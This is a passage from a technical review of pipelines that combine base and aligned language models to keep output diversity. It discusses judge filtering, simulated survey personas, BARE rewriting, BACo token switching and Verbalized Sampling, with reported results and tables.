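Requiring judges to agree removes errors, but it also removes unusual answers. Accepting an answer if any judge approves it keeps more of the unusual ones but lets through more bad ones, so this rule works best after a check for defects. A pipeline could also let each judge pick one answer for the shortlist.

Existing panels mostly aim for agreement. To build a test of reward models, *RMGAP* (2026) used two language models to review sets of four responses and a third to settle disagreements. All three applied the same minimum scores for quality, variety of style and consistency of meaning. Pombal and colleagues' majority vote, which reduced the advantage of GPT-5's own programs, also combined judges with the same task. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests using different models in the hope that they have different blind spots, but doesn't test this.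 Aligned models from different developers often give similar answers, so their preferences may be similar too, which would make the real gain smaller than in the table.

Pairwise comparison is safest within a mode, because a judge comparing two accounts of the Grand Canyon can't favour the Grand Canyon over Acadia. If 50 survivors fall into ten modes, finding a winner in each takes 40 comparisons, fewer than the 49 needed for a single overall winner. The judge can still prefer the more conventional account each time, which would give the traveller ten different destinations described in much the same way. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in direct comparisons than in separate scores.

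## Pipelines that have been built and their alternatives

Researchers in social science already simulate survey respondents with pipelines whose judge looks only for defects. Other researchers have combined base and aligned models differently. In one method, the aligned model rewrites each base-model sample, and in another, the two models take turns writing parts of a single answer.

### Simulated survey respondents

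In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate people whose political opinions vary as real people's do. They had base models with 24 to 70 billion parameters invent life stories by answering open-ended questions from an oral-history project. The models based each answer on the earlier ones, and an aligned model such as Gemini 2.0 or GPT-4o checked it.

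The aligned model rejected answers for only two reasons. One was a factual contradiction, as when a character born and raised in California later claimed to have always lived in another state. The other was text that didn't belong in an interview, such as computer code, a repeated question or a sound credit. The check placed no limits on the character's opinions. The base model kept sampling answers to the same question until one passed, so this is a threshold filter.

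The method produced about 40,000 life stories, averaging 2,500 tokens each. Its predecessor, *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), used a single prompt, "Tell me about yourself", and relied on people to remove the bad stories, which made it hard to scale.

Checking one answer at a time also filters out fewer unusual characters. Suppose, with invented rates, that the judge passes 90% of an ordinary character's answers and 60% of an unusual one's. If it rejected every ten-answer interview with a failed answer, 35% of the ordinary interviews would pass but only 0.6% of the unusual ones. If the base model redraws only the rejected answers, both characters' interviews are completed, although the judge may still change what the unusual character says.

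Kang and colleagues then matched the characters to real respondents by age, income, party and other traits, and had base models answer survey questions in character. They compared the simulated and human answers by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. In a survey of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, filtering the life stories cut this distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Kang and colleagues didn't compare this filter with a judge that scores quality, so the result supports checking for defects but doesn't show that stricter selection would be worse.

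They also tested a method in which GPT-4o, an aligned model, reasoned about how each person would answer. The next table uses one of their measures of hostility between the parties. Dividing the gap by the effect size gives the standard deviation of the answers.

| Source of the answers | Gap between parties | Effect size | Standard deviation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
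| Mixtral base model with filtered life stories | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

GPT-4o's simulated respondents varied about half as much as real people did, while the base model's varied somewhat more than real people. The two methods also used different prompts, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

In a follow-up, *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated games in which players share money with a stranger, and measured how much more the players gave to members of their own party. All the simulations below used the Mistral-Small base model and gave it the year of the original study.

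| Human study | Without consistency filtering | With consistency filtering | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 1.25 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

The match is impressive, but rejection may not have produced it. According to the paper, consistency filtering both removes implausible responses and reminds the model of the character's identity and party throughout the simulation. Such reminders alone could increase favouritism towards the character's party.

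Moon and colleagues also warn that consistency checks need care because real people contradict themselves, sometimes because they have dementia or are lying. A strict judge could remove those people from the simulated population. Yu, Suh and colleagues (*Anamnesis*, 2026) have since built a web platform that lets researchers without technical training run surveys with similar life-story methods.

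*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) shows roughly how many base-model answers pass a light check. The researchers presented survey questions as an interview, sampled 100 free-form answers to each, and had a judge try to match each answer to one of the survey's options. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, the judge could place 80% to 84% of the answers. This is far above the 2% and 5% acceptance rates used in earlier examples, probably because a survey answer only has to be clear enough to classify. The unplaced answers could still distort the results. If 20% of answers can't be placed and 40% of the rest match one option, that option's true share could be from 32% to 52%.

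### Rewriting each sample

A filter has to discard a good idea if the text around it is faulty. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) instead used an aligned model to rewrite every base-model sample, aiming to produce varied training data from very few examples. For school mathematics, the base model saw three problems with solutions and wrote new ones. The aligned model then edited each new problem separately and was told to correct errors, remove ambiguity and keep the theme. In one case, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B gave a wrong answer to its own question, and the Instruct version clarified the question and corrected the reasoning.

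To test the data, Zhu and colleagues trained a small aligned model on 1,000 generated problems and measured its accuracy on 500 problems from GSM8K. The similarity column shows the average similarity in meaning between the generated problems, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Training problems | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.8% |
| Llama Instruct | 0.421 | 17.8% or 22.4% |
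| Llama base | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Llama Instruct, rewritten by Llama Instruct | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Llama base, rewritten by Llama Instruct | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Llama Instruct, rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Llama base, rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

The paper gives two different accuracies for the unedited Instruct problems. Its headline improvement of 101% is the relative gain from the lower accuracy to 35.8%, and the gain from the higher one would be 60%.

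Starting from base-model problems added four or five points with either rewriter. With 500 test problems, chance could explain either difference alone, but the two agree. Rewriting the Instruct model's problems with GPT-4o added more, about eight points, if the higher starting figure is right. Much of BARE's gain therefore comes from the rewriting, whichever model wrote the first draft.

The gains were less consistent on other tasks. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, BARE's data raised accuracy on medical questions to 79%, compared with 73% for the Instruct model's data. BARE's data did slightly worse than the Instruct model's on general-knowledge questions and on predicting the output of programs.

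Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves the base model's variety, which is true of the mathematics problems but not of everything they generated. The average similarity between emails was 0.350 for the base model and 0.450 for the Instruct model. When the Instruct model rewrote the base model's emails, their similarity rose to 0.406, which removed more than half of the base model's advantage in variety. GPT-4o's rewriting left the emails almost as varied as before (0.356). But when GPT-4o rewrote messages for online newsgroups, their similarity rose from 0.162 to 0.285, higher than the 0.246 for messages the Instruct model wrote itself. Rewriting can therefore reduce variety, and how much depends on the task and the rewriter.

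In another quality test, Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o one generated item and three real ones and asked it to find the low-quality item. Random guessing would miss the generated item 75% of the time, but GPT-4o missed the Llama-rewritten newsgroup messages 93% of the time, usually choosing a real message instead. Zhu and colleagues suggest that miss rates above 75% arise because real collections contain uncommon items, which the judge mistakes for poor ones. A judge with that tendency would also reject uncommon items when filtering base-model samples.

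BARE does not test filtering as an alternative to rewriting. Some of the method's advantage could come from having fewer wrong solutions in the training data, and a filter could also remove those. A fair test would compare 1,000 rewritten problems with 1,000 filtered from a larger set of base-model problems.

### Switching between models within an answer

In BACo, Wang and colleagues' method, a small program called a router chooses which model supplies each token. In the best version, the aligned model supplies punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, the base model is used when its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, a sign that several continuations are plausible. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text. The aligned model always supplies the first token, and the answer can end only where the aligned model would most likely end it.

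Wang and colleagues compared BACo with the base and aligned models alone at various temperatures, several prompting methods, and a search method that penalises similar outputs. They also tried averaging the two models' next-token probabilities, and Nudging, in which an aligned model adds some tokens to a base model's text. The simplest combination took half its outputs from each model, which kept the base model's bad answers and made the average quality halfway between the two models'. None of the baselines had a judge select from base-model samples, so it isn't known whether BACo does better than selection.

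Wang and colleagues report that BACo jointly improved diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest baseline. They used 11 measures of diversity and two of quality, and drew a trade-off curve for every pairing. BACo's average area under the curve was 0.403, compared with 0.261 for Nudging, the next best. They also measured each method's share of the best available trade-offs. On measures of meaning, BACo provided 40.5% and the aligned model 29.2%, but the aligned model led by 39.0% to 32.7% once measures of wording were included. Wang and colleagues attribute this to high temperatures, which made the aligned model produce long, poor text with many different words.

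Four expert annotators preferred BACo's sets of outputs to the aligned model's for variety in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on WildChat. They also rated BACo's quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench, even though a reward model scored the two almost equally. The aligned outputs' reward score was 5.93 here, well below the 7.62 in the earlier pilot. The researchers may have raised the aligned model's temperature to match BACo's score, which would put the aligned model at a greater disadvantage in the human comparison than normal settings would.

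One version of BACo used an aligned model to judge individual words, deciding whether the text could branch at that point and whether the base model's word was acceptable. This version did worse than choosing between the models at random, with an area of 0.278 against 0.451 on NoveltyBench. That isn't strong evidence against judging finished answers, because a single word often reveals little about how a sentence will continue.

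BACo's test version took 22.9 seconds per sample, compared with 9.8 for the aligned model, and used about twice the memory. It still takes less compute than drawing dozens of base-model samples to find one good answer. When the threshold is set to strongly favour variety, one of the models tends to end the answer too soon.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes conformative decoding, another change to generation, to restore some of the variety that instruction-tuned models lose when writing stories.

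### Asking the aligned model for several answers

*Verbalized Sampling*, the alternative that needs the fewest resources, uses no base model. It prompts an aligned model for several answers at once, each with a probability, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". Even if the model's most likely joke about coffee is always the same, its most likely list of five has to contain different jokes. The paper attributes mode collapse to typicality bias, and reports that people rated more predictable answers as more helpful even when they had rated the answers equally correct.

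In creative writing, this prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time, with the same total number of answers. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. By the paper's measure, the prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models gained more from it. Very long lists reduced quality, so the researchers split larger requests over several calls.

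Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that asking for several items together helps, even without probabilities. GPT-4o's emails had an average similarity of 0.574 when it wrote each one independently and 0.363 when it wrote several in one reply, close to the Llama base model's 0.350. Models trained on BARE's data still did better than models trained on data from any of the prompting methods they tried, on all four tasks in that comparison. Similar average variety therefore doesn't guarantee equally useful data, but a designer should try asking for several items in one reply before generating a large base-model pool.

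### What remains of the base-model sample

Suppose a base-model sample recommends a lake town, describes its one good diner vividly, and puts the town in the wrong state. A judge that notices the mistake rejects the whole text. An aligned model that rewrites the text could correct the state and keep the town, but it might also replace the description of the diner with general praise for the scenery. BACo might avoid the mistake if the aligned model supplied the name of the state, but it can't change a word it has already written.

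| Method | What it keeps from the base model | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The whole text of each survivor | Nothing |
| Rewriting | Usually the idea, sometimes the wording | Errors, unclear wording and missing endings |
| Switching models | Some of the words, especially early ones | Nothing already written, though it can prevent some faults |
| Several answers in one prompt | Nothing, as it uses no base-model sample | Not applicable |

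Rewriting can bring back more of the aligned model's habits than selection can, because the aligned model generates the text again. Habits from any stage of its training can return, including ones that wouldn't affect its scores as a judge. BACo limits those habits to the words the aligned model supplies. The base model contributes most near the beginning of an answer, where a few words can determine the subject.

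Rewriting helps most when good ideas are rare and most of the texts containing them are faulty. In the earlier ten-mode example, where the filter accepted 5% of texts, a pipeline needed about 6,000 samples for a 95% chance of keeping the rarest mode. If an aligned model could repair every text without changing its idea, about 300 samples would be enough. A pipeline could also return accepted samples unchanged, rewrite only the rejected ones, and check that each rewrite still recommends the same place.
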